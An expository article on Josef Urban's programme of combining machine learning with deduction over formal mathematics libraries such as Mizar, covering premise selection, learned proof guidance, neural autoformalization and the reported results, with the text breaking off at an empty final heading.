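# Josef Urban on combining learning and deduction as a path to strong AI

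## What Urban argues, and why formal mathematics

Josef Urban is a computer scientist in Prague who works on automated reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to prove things. For more than two decades he has argued that machines will reason well only when deduction and learning improve each other. Deduction derives statements that follow with certainty from axioms and earlier theorems, while learning finds patterns in examples and applies them to new cases. (Researchers in the field often call learning "induction", which is different from the proof method called mathematical induction.) Urban thinks the best material for building such machines is mathematics that people have written out in a form a computer can check.

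Urban earned a master's degree in mathematics and, in 2004, a doctorate in computer science at Charles University in Prague. In March 2003, while still a doctoral student, he released a translation that let automated provers use the Mizar Mathematical Library, then the largest collection of computer-checked mathematics. The *Scientific CV of Josef Urban, Ph.D.* lists a visiting post in Miami in 2006 and 2007, six years at Radboud University Nijmegen from 2009, and a position at the Czech Technical University in Prague since September 2015. He also directs AI4REASON, a nonprofit research institute that he and three colleagues founded in Prague in September 2025.

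### One theorem and eighty thousand facts

Take a small theorem about sets: if every member of X belongs to Y, and every member of Y belongs to Z, then every member of X belongs to Z. A textbook prints this as "If X ⊆ Y ⊆ Z, then X ⊆ Z". In a talk, Urban (2022), in *Combining Learning and Deduction over Formal Math Corpora*, put the Mizar version beside it:

`X c= Y & Y c= Z implies X c= Z;`

In the Mizar line, "c=" stands for ⊆, and the chain X ⊆ Y ⊆ Z, which a human reader splits without noticing, is written as two conditions joined by "&". Mizar is a proof assistant, software in which people (and lately AI systems) write formal statements and proofs. Its proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and the definitions, theorems and proofs that pass go into a formal library, where later proofs can use them. Automatically translating the textbook line into the Mizar line is called autoformalization.

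An automated prover searches for a proof without human help. Many provers start by supposing that the theorem is false and then look for a contradiction. To prove that X ⊆ Z whenever X ⊆ Y and Y ⊆ Z, such a prover supposes that some element e lies in X but not in Z. Because X ⊆ Y, e lies in Y, and because Y ⊆ Z, e also lies in Z, which contradicts the supposition. The only library fact this proof needs is the definition of ⊆.

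With the whole Mizar library, which had about 80,000 facts in 2003, the same prover has some 3.2 billion pairs to try. Most pairs do not combine, but each one that does yields a new statement, which can then combine with others. The prover might still stumble on a proof as short as this one, but with anything much longer, it runs out of time deriving statements irrelevant to the goal. Giving provers thousands of axioms "was usually hopeless in 2005", according to *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (Urban and Vyskočil, 2013), and even in 2010 a leading prover without help solved only 2% of the problems drawn from the full library.

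An automated prover needs a way to choose the few earlier facts likely to help with a new proof, a task known as premise selection. Urban's idea was to train a program on old proofs to make that choice. His system MaLARea does this in a prove-and-learn loop, where the new proofs from each round become training data for the next. A hammer uses the same methods to help people write formal proofs. It sends the proof assistant's current goal to automated provers, together with the selected premises.

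### The argument of 2013

Urban made the general case most compactly in a two-page abstract of 2013, *AI over Large Formal Knowledge Bases*. He begins with three "semantic dreams" as old as the computer. There is scientific AI, which would help with research and reasoning in general. There is automated proving strong enough to attack nontrivial theorems. And there is the QED dream, in which all of mathematics, perhaps with programming and the exact sciences, exists in a form that computers fully understand and verify. Urban's own motive is scientific AI, and he takes it a long way past mathematics, through physics, biology and medicine to economics, law and politics. (Politics "might really seem a bit far-fetched", he grants, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had dreamed of it in public in 1999.)

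Urban uses "strong AI" to mean AI that understands and reasons across mathematics and the sciences. Philosophers use the phrase for a different idea, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Urban's goal is narrower in one respect than what most people now mean by general AI. Roger Jones, who met Urban at a conference in Oxford and described his three dreams in a blog post, *FLOC and Urban* (2018), noticed that they leave out common sense.

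Urban sees two obstacles. Computers do not fully understand the fields in question, and programs reason weakly even about what they do understand. He cites proof assistants as evidence that understanding does not guarantee strong reasoning. In a formal library every concept has a definition and every proof has passed the checker, so in a sense the computer understands the material very well. Yet in 2013 these systems reasoned far less powerfully than trained humans, and people supplied the missing reasoning by hand. By 2002 the Mizar team had formalized over half of an advanced textbook, the *Compendium of Continuous Lattices*, without strong automation. The mathematician Tom Hales estimated the work on Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres, at about 20 person-years.

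Still, Urban believes the obstacles are related, and he explained how in an interview later that year with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*. Mathematicians write at such a high level that a reader may have to discover long chains of reasoning just to parse a sentence and fill its gaps. *Some Combinations of Machine Learning and Theorem Proving*, the slides for a later talk (Urban 2024), gives the example of the formula "sin ( 0 * x ) = cos pi / 2". A parser trained on pairs of informal and formal text produced 16 readings. Deduction then eliminated those the writer could not have meant. Only 11 passed the type checks of the proof assistant HOL Light, and a hammer proved all but three of these. Those three read the right-hand side as (cos π)/2, which is −1/2, while the left-hand side is sin 0, which is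 0. The equation holds if the right-hand side is read as cos(π/2), which is also 0.

This is the meaning of the abstract's central claim that good understanding combines "knowledge, reasoning and pattern discovery". Urban adds that understanding can change, because a theorem can become very easy once somebody finds the right conceptual framework, and that finding the framework is the hard part, which again takes both deduction and learning. If all this is right, researchers who want strong AI should practise combining the two on material that suits both, and in Urban's opinion no material had so far proved better than large formal libraries. This conclusion is modest, since it concerns where to do the research and leaves open whether other material might serve.

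### Why formal libraries

The requirement that the material suit both learning and deduction goes back to Urban's doctoral thesis, *Exploring and Combining Deductive and Inductive Reasoning in Large Libraries of Formalized Mathematics* (2004). Urban observed there that learning methods tolerate mistakes, since one wrong item in the data hardly matters, but usually cannot show that a hypothesis is correct. Deduction can show this, but one false axiom may invalidate everything derived from it. A system that does both therefore needs data plentiful enough to learn from and exact enough to reason from. Formal libraries meet both requirements. Ordinary text is plentiful, but nobody has fully specified what it means, and the small problems on which provers traditionally worked are exact but come with a handful of axioms and little accumulated knowledge.

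Mizar also had practical advantages. Its library is built on ordinary logic and set theory, which is close to what working mathematicians assume. By 2012 it contained more than 50,000 theorems and 10,000 definitions, all connected and written in consistent notation.

Formal libraries also record advanced human thought, because people wrote most of the proofs. This point is central to the summary of Urban's European Research Council grant, which was awarded under the Council's 2014 call and began in 2015. The summary, published in the European Union's research database CORDIS, describes the libraries as concentrating "centuries of deep human thinking" and promises a "unique path to large-scale semantic AI". The word "unique" is typical of a grant application and goes further than the 2013 argument. The project had a much more modest measurable target of automatically proving at least 50% more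 theorems in verification projects such as Flyspeck and the operating-system kernel seL4.

In formal mathematics, a machine can check its own output, an advantage with no real counterpart in most of machine learning. Suppose a trained program recommends premises for a theorem that differ from the ones the human author used. Urban and Vyskočil point out that one can run a prover on the recommended premises, and if it finds a proof, the recommendation was right, and possibly cleverer than the human's choice. The usual test, which compares the program's answer with the human one, would count it as a failure. In one early experiment, 329 of the 2,408 proofs found this way used fewer premises than the originals.

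The check is only as reliable as the formal statement, though. When Urban ran provers on the first translation of the Mizar library, he found that 625 of 27,449 supposed theorems did not follow from their premises, because the translation had simplified too much. He rebuilt the translation from 2005 onwards, partly for that reason.

Urban likes to cite older authorities in his talks. In the slides for *Machine Learning for Automated Reasoning* (Urban, 2018), he quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, for whom "true mathematical reasoning is a real induction", and concludes that strong reasoning engines must combine deduction with learning from data. It would be a stretch to treat the quotation as evidence, because Poincaré was writing about human mathematicians, and partly about mathematical induction, the proof method. More usefully, Urban also cites Alan Turing, who asked in 1950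 which field a learning machine should start on and mentioned chess as a popular suggestion. Urban suggests trying large libraries of computer-understandable mathematics.

### Three other views

The people who first promoted QED were wary of this programme. The anonymous QED Manifesto of 1994 called for a computer system holding all important mathematical knowledge in checked form, and some of its contributors complained that potential helpers "have been distracted away by the enticing lure of AI or AR" (AR is automated reasoning). They agreed that the grand visions of AI were more interesting than a finished QED system, but they thought the system was worth building, by hand if necessary.

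Urban and Vyskočil answer that formalization and automation are "two sides of the same coin". Libraries give provers realistic material to work on, and provers take over the tedious work that keeps libraries small. The history partly supports the Manifesto's side, since Mizar needed about 40 years of nearly all human labour to reach 1,200 articles, and without that work Urban would have had nothing to train on. His reply is stronger about the future. Without better automation, he told Muehlhauser, formalization "will remain a slow, costly and marginal effort".

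Another alternative is to improve the provers by hand, as most of the field was still doing in 2013. Jones came away from the Oxford conference impressed by how well this had worked for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be true. Better algorithms alone had made them about a hundred times faster in a decade. In the interview, Urban allowed that somebody might invent a completely new proving method, and he thought hand-programmed techniques could go quite far in software verification, because code "is generally not so diverse as" mathematics. He objects to relying on them for mathematics because of that diversity. General-purpose search relies on brute force and faces too many possibilities even on problems that mathematicians find easy, and no one knows how to write down all the guidance mathematicians use.

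In June 2018 the mathematician Timothy Chow suggested that learning alone might nearly be enough, in a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics titled *A speculative prediction about theorem-proving AI*. Chow proposed formalizing large parts of mathematics, treating the result as raw data, and letting an AI extract patterns and produce new theorems, proofs and conjectures. The machine could stay "dumb" and "uncreative", since it would be trained on enough human mathematics to mimic it. Chow thought the data would even solve the old puzzle of how to explain to a computer which theorems are *interesting*, because the library is full of examples that humans chose to prove.

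Urban replied within hours: "This has been my program for the last 20 years." He added that the proportion of people who considered it crazy was going down significantly. He did not address the difference between Chow's hope of doing without creativity and the 2013 abstract, which singles out new conceptual frameworks as the hard part of understanding. Neither of them tried to settle in that exchange whether imitation, repeated and checked often enough, eventually produces such frameworks.

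### From mathematics to the other sciences

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from mathematics to fields such as biology or law. Even if machines learn to read whole mathematics textbooks, verify them and use them to solve nontrivial problems (in 2013 Urban expected the reading part within 20 years), it is unclear why that would give us AI for other fields. In the abstract, Urban says only that "a lot of motivation will be provided" for treating other sciences in the same way. He doesn't explain there why people who try this should be expected to succeed.

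Urban gave Muehlhauser something closer to a mechanism. He said mathematics is "the only field with deep formal semantics", so it is where one can study how precise meaning relates to the language people actually write. This "might also eventually lead" to better understanding of natural language and to strong AI for other sciences. A system that has learned to turn loose mathematical prose into logic could plausibly apply that skill to other prose. But if mathematics is the only field of its kind, a system that moves to medicine loses the exact definitions and the checker, which were the main reasons for starting with mathematics. A proof checker can't certify a diagnosis, because somebody first has to state the relevant medicine as axioms, and those may be wrong.

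By 2013 there was a little evidence from outside mathematics. Urban and Vyskočil report that MaLARea had worked on problems from SUMO, a large collection of general concepts written in logic. As in mathematics, people had already done the formalizing, so the result is evidence about reasoning in a new field but not about the harder problem of translating the field into logic. Urban seems more tentative about this part of the programme than about the rest. The 2024 slides list it under "Blue Sky AI Visions" and put a question mark after the suggestion that formal theories might be "better than scanning books".

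### Danger, and proof as a repair

Urban has said little about the dangers of AI in the writings and talks discussed here. In 2013 he told Muehlhauser that mathematicians had no reason to "fear AI" (at least at the moment), but he was answering a question about whether software would take over some of their jobs. He said more and more mathematicians were wondering why computers understood and helped with so little of their work.

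In the same answer, Urban warned that societies depend on ever more complex hardware, software, and legal, political and economic systems, which are "all buggy and easy to hack and break". He thought formal proof could reduce this danger, and he saw fixing these systems as a great opportunity for mathematically minded people with good automation. He also mentioned with approval McCarthy's idea that formal proof might become a strong criterion in policy making. Engineers had already formally verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler, but laws and institutions are harder to verify. Once someone has written a statute and its intended consequences in logic, a proof can show that the statute has those consequences, but the drafters must still decide which consequences they want.

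Urban's closest later statement on the subject is a line in the 2024 slides. He wrote that formal verification matters more and more, "regardless of the crazier AI existential threat stories", and gave resistance to cyberattacks that use language models as an example. He did not say on the slide which stories he meant or what he thought of the others.

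## Provers that learn from their own proofs

Urban's argument rests on the practical claim that a prover that learns from its own proofs will go on to prove more. He and his colleagues have tested this mainly on the Mizar library. They applied the cycle of proving and learning first to choosing premises, then to search settings, and eventually to every step of the search.

### Choosing premises: MaLARea

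MaLARea, the Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning, was already running by 2007. It treats the automated prover as a black box and learns only which premises to give it:

1. Describe every statement in the library by features, such as the symbols and terms it contains.
2. Train a premise selector on the known proofs, so that it connects the features of a statement with the premises that helped to prove it.
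3. Run the provers on every open problem, with the highest-ranked premises and a time limit.
4. Add the new proofs to the training data, along with any counterexamples from failed attempts.
5. Go back to step 2.

Five small lemmas about sets are enough to illustrate the loop. X ∩ Y contains the members that X and Y share, and X \ Y contains the members of X that are not in Y.

1. Every subset of a finite set is finite.
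2. X ∩ Y ⊆ X.
3. If X ∩ Y and X \ Y are both finite, then X is finite.
4. If X is finite and Z ⊆ X ∩ Y, then Z is finite.
5. If X is finite, then (X ∩ Y) ∩ Z is finite.

Suppose lemmas 1 to 3 are in the library, 4 and 5 are unproved, and the prover can handle only two premises before it times out. There are no proofs to learn from yet, so the selector compares symbols (counting "finite" and "subset" as symbols). A library lemma gets a point for each symbol it shares with the goal and loses a point for each of its symbols that the goal lacks.

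For lemma 4, lemmas 1 and 2 score 2 each, and lemma 3 scores only 1 because of the "\". The prover gets lemmas 1 and 2, which are enough to prove lemma 4. X ∩ Y is a subset of the finite set X, so it is finite. Z is a subset of X ∩ Y, so Z is finite too.

Lemma 5 needs the same two premises, but the selector misses them because lemma 5 doesn't mention subsets. Lemma 3 now scores 1, while lemmas 1 and 2 score 0. The prover gets lemma 3 and, say, lemma 1, and fails.

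In round two, the selector can learn from the proof of lemma 4, which used lemmas 1 and 2. Each premise of an earlier proof earns an extra point for every symbol that the proved lemma shares with the new goal. Lemma 4 shares "finite" and "∩" with lemma 5, so lemmas 1 and 2 rise to 2 points and overtake lemma 3. The prover then applies them twice to prove lemma 5. The selector has learned to use facts about subsets for goals about finite intersections, a connection that does not appear in the wording of lemma 5.

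The failed attempt is also useful. If "∩" is read as union, lemmas 1 and 3 are still true but lemma 5 is false, so lemma 5 cannot be proved from those two premises. Lemma 2 is also false under this reading, which makes it a good candidate for the missing premise. MaLARea collects such counterexamples as small finite models and uses the truth or falsity of each statement in them as additional features. *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* (2014) points out that a statement and its negation look very similar when compared only by their symbols, but can be distinguished by their truth values in the models.

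Urban told Muehlhauser that it is often better to find and learn from a machine proof than to use one of the library's many human proofs, because some proofs are easy for people but hard for provers. In slides from 2013, he puts the benefit of training on the shortest machine proofs at about 10%.

The loop can also learn from bad proofs. Urban and Vyskočil recall that in 2007 MaLARea quickly solved every problem in a set exported from Isabelle, another proof assistant, including some that were supposed to be hard. The translation was unsound, which made the proofs, and anything a program might have learned from them, worthless.

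### Evolving the search: BliStr

Even with the right premises, a prover has to search for a proof. The prover E has many settings that control this search, and a strategy is one choice of values for all of them. *BliStr* (Urban, 2013) describes a program that evolves strategies without any information about what the settings mean.

BliStr (the Blind Strategymaker) first finds the problems that each strategy solves with the least search. It then takes one strategy and varies its settings, with a time limit of about a second per problem, until the strategy solves those problems with less search. BliStr then runs the improved strategy on the whole collection with a longer time limit, and any newly solved problems can be used for training. Urban reasoned that mathematicians also learn to solve hard problems by becoming very good at easier ones. A colleague suggested that he target the unsolved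 problems directly instead. Urban tried this for seven hours on 403 of them, and the resulting strategy solved 15.

On 1,000 Mizar problems, E's six most useful built-in strategies had together solved 597. After 30 hours BliStr had a set of 22 strategies that solved 670. Each strategy had 60 seconds per problem in both cases, so the new set used almost four times as much computing time. But the improvement survives a fairer comparison, since with 10 seconds each the 22 strategies still solved 659, in less total time than the original six. On 400 problems that BliStr had not trained on, a selection of 16 new strategies solved 253, against 233 for the old six. Vampire, a rival prover, solved 273. (Its developer told Urban that he used similar techniques.)

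### Guiding single steps: MaLeCoP and ENIGMA

Premise selection ends before the search begins, and a strategy stays fixed throughout the search. By 2013 Urban also had a prototype, MaLeCoP, that put the learner inside the prover. The prover splits a goal into branches and must close each one, and MaLeCoP learns from closed branches as well as from finished proofs. According to Urban, this made searches about 20 times shorter on one set of Mizar problems. He called it "still quite a prototype", and making it efficient took a lot of work, because calling the learner at every step takes time in which an unguided prover could try many more steps.

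ENIGMA applied the idea inside E with much faster learners. E turns a problem into clauses, which are statements of the form "A or B or not C", and keeps most of them on a waiting pile. It repeatedly takes one clause from the pile, combines it with all the clauses it has already processed, and adds the results to the pile. The pile grows very quickly, so success depends heavily on which clause E takes next. After each successful search, E labels each clause it took as useful if it ended up in the proof and useless otherwise. ENIGMA trains a classifier on these labels and uses it to choose clauses in the next search.

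Most of the clauses that E selects turn out to be useless, so a classifier can be accurate overall and still miss most of the useful ones. The first classifier in an experiment described in *ENIGMA* (2017) was right 98% of the time but recognized only 12.5% of the useful clauses. The developers then added new proofs to the training data and repeated every useful example ten times. Overall accuracy fell to 93%, but recognition of useful clauses rose to 81.8%, and E solved 57 competition problems instead of 52.

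Two years later, Jakubův and Urban (2019) ran the largest early test in *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*. They ran E for 10 seconds on each of 57,880 Mizar problems, with the premises from the human proofs. They tested each trained model both on its own, choosing every clause, and combined with E's ordinary rules, choosing about half.

| Training | Solved, model chooses every clause | Solved, model chooses about half |
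|---|---|---|
| No model | 14,933 | 14,933 |
| Round 1 | 16,574 | 20,366 |
| Round 2 | 21,564 | 22,839 |
| Round 3 | 22,413 | 23,467 |
| Round 4 | 22,910 | 23,753 |
| Round 4, deeper decision trees | 24,159 | 24,701 |
| Round 4, deepest decision trees | 25,100 | 25,397 |

The total rose by 70%, from 14,933 to 25,397, but repeated training accounts for only part of the increase. In the right-hand column, the first training added 5,433 problems, and the next three rounds added 2,473, 628 and 286. The last 1,644 came from larger models trained on the same data as the ordinary round-4 model. They solved more problems even though they processed about 3,900 clauses a second instead of 5,700. In a longer run on 10,000 problems, the gain per round fell from 717 to 16 by the fifth round, then rose slightly to 38 and 52.

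Sharing the choice with E's ordinary rules helped in every round, though less and less. It added 3,792 solved problems after the first training but only 297 with the deepest trees. So the model gradually replaced most of what the ordinary rules had contributed.

The baseline was a single strategy, itself produced by automated evolution. The six best evolved strategies, given 10 seconds each, together solved 22,068 problems, while the best learned strategy solved 26,107 in 60 seconds. This 18% improvement is still large, but much smaller than 70%. Jakubův and Urban also report no separate test set, and by the last round the model had trained on proofs of many of the problems it was credited with solving. Later experiments held out some problems for testing, and the gains persisted.

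### What the Mizar percentages count

From April 2020 a larger group ran the loop for well over a year, with neural networks added. On 26 July 2021 it passed 75% of the Mizar problems, with 43,414 solved, and by September it had solved 43,717. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training had by then used more than three million proofs.

A problem counts towards this 75% if any of the systems solved it in any run, whatever the time limit and whether a person or a program chose the premises. The same paper reports another evaluation that is a better guide to what a user could expect with a new theorem. There, the programs chose the premises from the whole library, the time limit was 420 seconds, and the test problems had not been used in training. The best combination of methods solved 58.4% of the problems, compared with about 40.6% in a similar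 evaluation almost ten years earlier.

Some of the proofs are clever. One Mizar theorem states that, in the Fibonacci sequence F(1) = 1, F(2) = 1, F(3) = 2 and so on, if n and m are prime and m divides F(n), then m divides no earlier Fibonacci number. The human proof takes 122 lines and uses induction. The premise selector instead found an older lemma in the library, gcd(F(k), F(n)) = F(gcd(k, n)), where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If m divided both F(n) and an earlier F(k), it would divide F(gcd(k, n)). But n is prime and k is smaller, so gcd(k, n) is 1, and m would divide F(1) = 1, which is impossible.

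In their survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, Blaauwbroek, Cerna, Urban and colleagues (2024) hope that such loops will produce ever longer chains of reasoning and "possibly novel proof ideas". The chains had already grown from tens of steps in the early examples of 2020 to several hundred a year later. The Fibonacci proof is at least new to the library, but people had stated both the theorem and the lemma that made it easy, as they had every other problem in these experiments.

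Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024), in *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, used cvc5, a prover that works mainly by substituting concrete terms for variables. They evolved strategies for it with Grackle, BliStr's successor, and solved 3,021 of the 14,163 remaining problems, which raised the pooled total to 46,738, or 80.7%. About half of the 3,021 could be solved with cvc5's stock strategies, so a large part of the gain came from using a different kind of prover.

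Later that year, in *Machine Learning for Quantifier Selection in cvc5*, Jakubův, Janota and colleagues (2024) trained a model to decide which general statements cvc5 should apply to concrete terms. On 2,896 unseen problems with human-chosen premises, the best set of six strategies solved 1,960, up from 1,614. In September 2026, in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) reported that learned clause selection had doubled the number of problems solved by Vampire's default strategy, from 1,543 to 3,101 of 5,000 unseen Mizar problems, in about 12 seconds each.

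It is easy to mix these numbers up:

| Reported | Solved | Who chose the premises | Time per problem | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 43.9% | People | 10 s | One strategy |
| 2021 | 75.5% | People or programs | Varied | Success in any run |
| 2023 | 58.4% | Programs | 420 s | One combination of methods, unseen problems |
| June 2024 | 80.7% | People or programs | Varied | Success in any run |
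| August 2024 | 67.7% | People | 360 s | Six strategies, unseen problems |
| September 2026 | 62.0% | People | About 12 s | One strategy, unseen problems |

### The forecast and the grant

Urban ended his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser by making what he called a "concrete and refutable prediction". At the time, provers that chose their own premises could prove 40% of the Mizar lemmas and 47% of the Flyspeck lemmas. He said that in 20 years they would prove 80% of both, on the same hardware and the same versions of the libraries.

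The pooled totals of 75% and 80.7% do not settle this, because they combine many runs, some much longer, and allow human-chosen premises. The 58.4% result is the closest match. It is a little under halfway from 40.6% to 80%, and Urban and his colleagues published it about halfway through the 20 years. It also relied partly on graphics processors, which a strict reading of the forecast rules out. Jakubův and colleagues don't consider this a major issue, since one of their strongest systems runs on ordinary processors. The provers of 2024 and 2026 would probably do better than 58.4% in the same test, but their published Mizar scores come from problems with human-chosen premises. So the forecast for Mizar is still open and could well come true by 2033.

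There is less evidence for Flyspeck. In 2014 Urban offered to bet up to €10,000 on several predictions, including that provers would reach 60% on both the Mizar and Flyspeck libraries by 2024. The 2023 paper considers this prediction largely fulfilled. For Flyspeck, it cites a system called TacticToe, which proved 66.4% of a related library, but acknowledges that TacticToe benefited from procedures experts had written for that material. For Mizar, the winning combination solved 60.4% of the problems used to select it and 58.4% of the unseen ones, slightly below the predicted 60%.

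In all these percentages, a one-line consequence counts as much as a major theorem, and most of the lemmas are small. Urban told Muehlhauser that provers succeeded only on lemmas that were quite easy to prove from others already in the library. Provers have since handled harder problems. Those that cvc5 newly solved in 2024 have human proofs averaging 41 lines, about a page of a research paper.

Urban's European Research Council grant, also named AI4REASON, had a target of proving at least 50% more theorems. Its final report, CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence for Large-Scale Computer-Assisted Reasoning*, puts the improvement over large theories at 40–70%. The upper end comes from the 2019 experiment, whose theorem counts the report rounds to 15,000 and 25,000. That result is well above the target, but it was measured on Mizar, with human-chosen premises and a single strategy as the baseline.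 The report gives no separate figure for Flyspeck or seL4, the projects named in the target.

### Moving to other libraries

If the loop is to lead towards general reasoning, what it learns should be useful outside the problems it trained on, and within Mizar it is. Jakubův and colleagues tested their best model on 13,370 theorems from newer Mizar articles, more than half of which contained terms that were not in its training data. E proved 5,934 of them with the model's guidance and 3,751 without learned guidance. The advantage was about as large as on the old library, probably because the model's input leaves out the names of symbols and represents only how a problem uses them.

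The gains did not carry over between libraries. Chvalovský and colleagues trained separate models on Mizar, on problems from the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq, and on TPTP, a mixed collection of test problems for provers. Each model helped on its own material but eventually did worse on the others than Vampire's default strategy, which uses no learning. Only a TPTP model seemed to be an exception, helping on Mizar, but that gain disappeared once they removed the Mizar problems that TPTP contains.

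They suspect that the models mostly learn to handle how each library encodes its problems, and learn less about proof search in general, but they have not yet found one dominant explanation by analysing individual cases. A single model trained on all four collections for 17 days performed almost as well as the four specialist models.

Learned guidance also adds less when a prover already has many different strategies. After a 20-day search for good strategies, Chvalovský and colleagues found that adding guided strategies to the pool increased the number of problems solved by 4.1% overall, and by 12.2% with a limit of about 10 seconds. Short limits matter in a hammer because somebody is waiting for the answer.

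## Neural networks and early language models

Urban had used machine learning for more than a decade before researchers applied deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to theorem proving on a large scale. In slides from 2013, he advised his colleagues to "do the obvious first" and not to push resource-intensive AI where ordinary AI works better. He warned that a researcher's sense of "AI coolness" may be "totally wrong on the large scale", so researchers should use large evaluations to decide what to try next.

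In 2003 it was unclear whether a program could choose the premises for a proof, or whether this was "a mysterious power of mathematicians". That year Urban used a fairly simple method to train the Mizar Proof Advisor on about 50,000 proofs. Its first 100 recommendations included about 70% of the premises a new theorem needed.

### The price of a slow model

MaLeCoP, the prototype with a learner inside the prover, searched in far fewer steps. But its off-the-shelf learner was 1,000 times slower than the bare prover, according to Urban (2022) in *Training ENIGMAs, CoPs, and Other Thinking Creatures*. If a prover consults such a learner at every step, a search with a twentieth of the steps still takes about 50 times as long. In 2015 Urban and Cezary Kaliszyk, a frequent collaborator, rebuilt the system around a much faster version of the same simple learner. The new system solved 15% more problems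 than the untrained prover.

Speed matters less in premise selection, which happens before the search, so it was a sensible place to try neural networks.

### DeepMath

*DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016), which Urban wrote with five researchers at Google, describes a system of three neural networks. The first turns the theorem to be proved into a list of numbers, the second does the same for a statement from the library, and the third uses both lists to estimate the probability that the statement will help prove the theorem. The first two networks need to process each statement only once, which makes it practical to score every possible pair.

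The first networks processed formulas character by character, without hand-designed features. They had little information about rare symbols, and 60% of the words in the translated Mizar library occur fewer than ten times. A second version therefore represented each defined symbol by the numbers that the first version had computed for its definition. When the researchers also trained the network on useless premises it had ranked too high, as examples of wrong answers, the number of theorems proved from the top 16 premises doubled.

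They compared the networks with a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar earlier theorems and recommends the premises used in their proofs. The prover E received the top 16 premises, then the top 32, and so on up to 1,024. The test set had 2,742 theorems.

| Premises given to E (at most) | Proved with nearest neighbours | Proved with the best neural combination |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 674 | 835 |
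| 64 | 1,399 | 1,470 |
| 256 | 1,709 | 1,780 |
| 1,024 | 1,786 | 1,862 |

The neural ranking was 24% better when E received only 16 premises, but its lead shrank to 4% at the end, a small gain for models that each trained on up to 20 graphics processors. The final score, 67.9%, is not comparable with the Mizar percentages in the previous section because the test used only theorems that provers had already proved. The networks were more useful as a supplement. One of them and the nearest-neighbour method together proved 74.25% of the test set, while two neural models together proved only 69.8%. Two of the new selectors also led to 823 proofs of theorems that no prover had proved before.

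*A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) counts DeepMath among the seminal works on neural premise selection. Urban came to prefer a different kind of network, one that ignores the names of symbols. Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban tested this kind in *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019), and ENIGMA later used it. Such a network can apply what it learns about groups written with + to groups written with ×. In 2022 Urban considered such transfer unusual in large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

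### Translating LaTeX into Mizar

Urban's next neural experiment dealt with language. A network needs many pairs of matching sentences to learn translation, and hardly any existed for mathematics. The Flyspeck proof and the book it follows, for example, had only about 500 matching statements.

Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018), in *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, got around this by generating informal text from formal mathematics. Over more than two decades, Grzegorz Bancerek of the Mizar team had developed a program that turns Mizar articles into readable English with LaTeX formulas (LaTeX is the typesetting system most mathematicians use) for publication in a journal. Wang and his co-authors extended it to the statements inside proofs and obtained 1,056,478 pairs of Mizar statements and their LaTeX versions. They then trained networks to translate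 the LaTeX back into Mizar.

The network has an encoder, which reads the LaTeX sentence one token at a time, and a decoder, which writes the Mizar sentence the same way. In the basic design, the decoder works from a single summary of the whole input sentence. A mechanism called attention lets it give more weight to different parts of the input for each token it writes. Attention raised the share of perfect translations from 38% to 58%, and a larger network reached 65.73% after 11 hours of training on an ordinary server.

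A translation counted as perfect only if it matched the Mizar original token for token. More than half of the 105,247 test sentences also occurred in the training data, which inflates the score on the full test set. On the 48,102 new sentences, the best network got 47.77% right. However, requiring an exact match is too strict, because Mizar often allows several wordings for one statement. Partway through training, for example, a network correctly stated that the limit of the sum of two convergent sequences is the sum of their limits, but its variable names differed from the original's, so the translation would count as a failure.

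A bigger limitation is that a program wrote all the LaTeX. The network learned to undo Bancerek's rules, which are intricate but far more regular than human prose. *Thinking Machines* (2025) makes the same criticism but accepts that the experiments showed autoformalization is feasible. A follow-up by Wang, Kaliszyk and colleagues, *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar* (2019), also tried methods that need no matching pairs and could in principle learn directly from human text.

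### A second loop, and a change of mind

Urban wanted translation to be part of another feedback loop, which Alemi and colleagues had sketched in 2016. Provers could already help eliminate wrong readings, as with the sine and cosine formula described earlier. In the loop, the surviving statements and proofs would also go into the library as background facts and as training data for the prover. A stronger prover could then fill larger gaps in the next text. The 2018 experiments included only the translator, with checking by provers left for later.

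In 2013 Urban expected machines to be able to read most mathematical textbooks within 20 years. He used a similar timescale in a 2014 talk, where he thinks he coined the word "auto-formalization". That year he bet that within 25 years, by 2039, software would correctly parse half of the main statements in master's-level textbooks.

The 2018 results made him more optimistic. Urban (2026) writes in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* that he "started to believe" his "own autoformalization propaganda" and thought the technology would be usable much sooner. When he showed the bet again in 2022, he added that this "may be faster than I expected". He remained cautious about harder goals, guessing in the same slides that people with computer help would formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2050 and that a fully automatic proof would come by 2070.

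### Language models and the turn to cheaper loops

In 2020 Urban and Jan Jakubův trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the Mizar library. They were interested in conjecturing, especially finding intermediate statements that split a hard theorem into easier parts. Urban joked that a program which could always do this would have "solved math", since a hammer could prove the parts.

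GPT-2 was some way from that. In one experiment it produced 33,100 intermediate statements, of which ENIGMA proved about 9,000. Some of the others were false. To show that the secant function increases between 0 and π/2, for example, the model proposed that every differentiable function is increasing. But one statement that was too hard for the prover was a correct fact about when a finite group is commutative, as two algebraists confirmed. (It also holds for infinite groups.)

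Urban writes that he mostly turned to loops that needed fewer resources when he saw companies with far more money taking up the subject at about this time. He also had a scientific reservation about big models. Their developers often don't disclose the training data, and he warned in 2024 that it may include the test problems or translations of them. He occasionally gave ChatGPT a short paper to formalize, but at first it was not very good at longer work. He started a large project with language models, on a topology textbook, only in late 2025.

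### Programs for integer sequences

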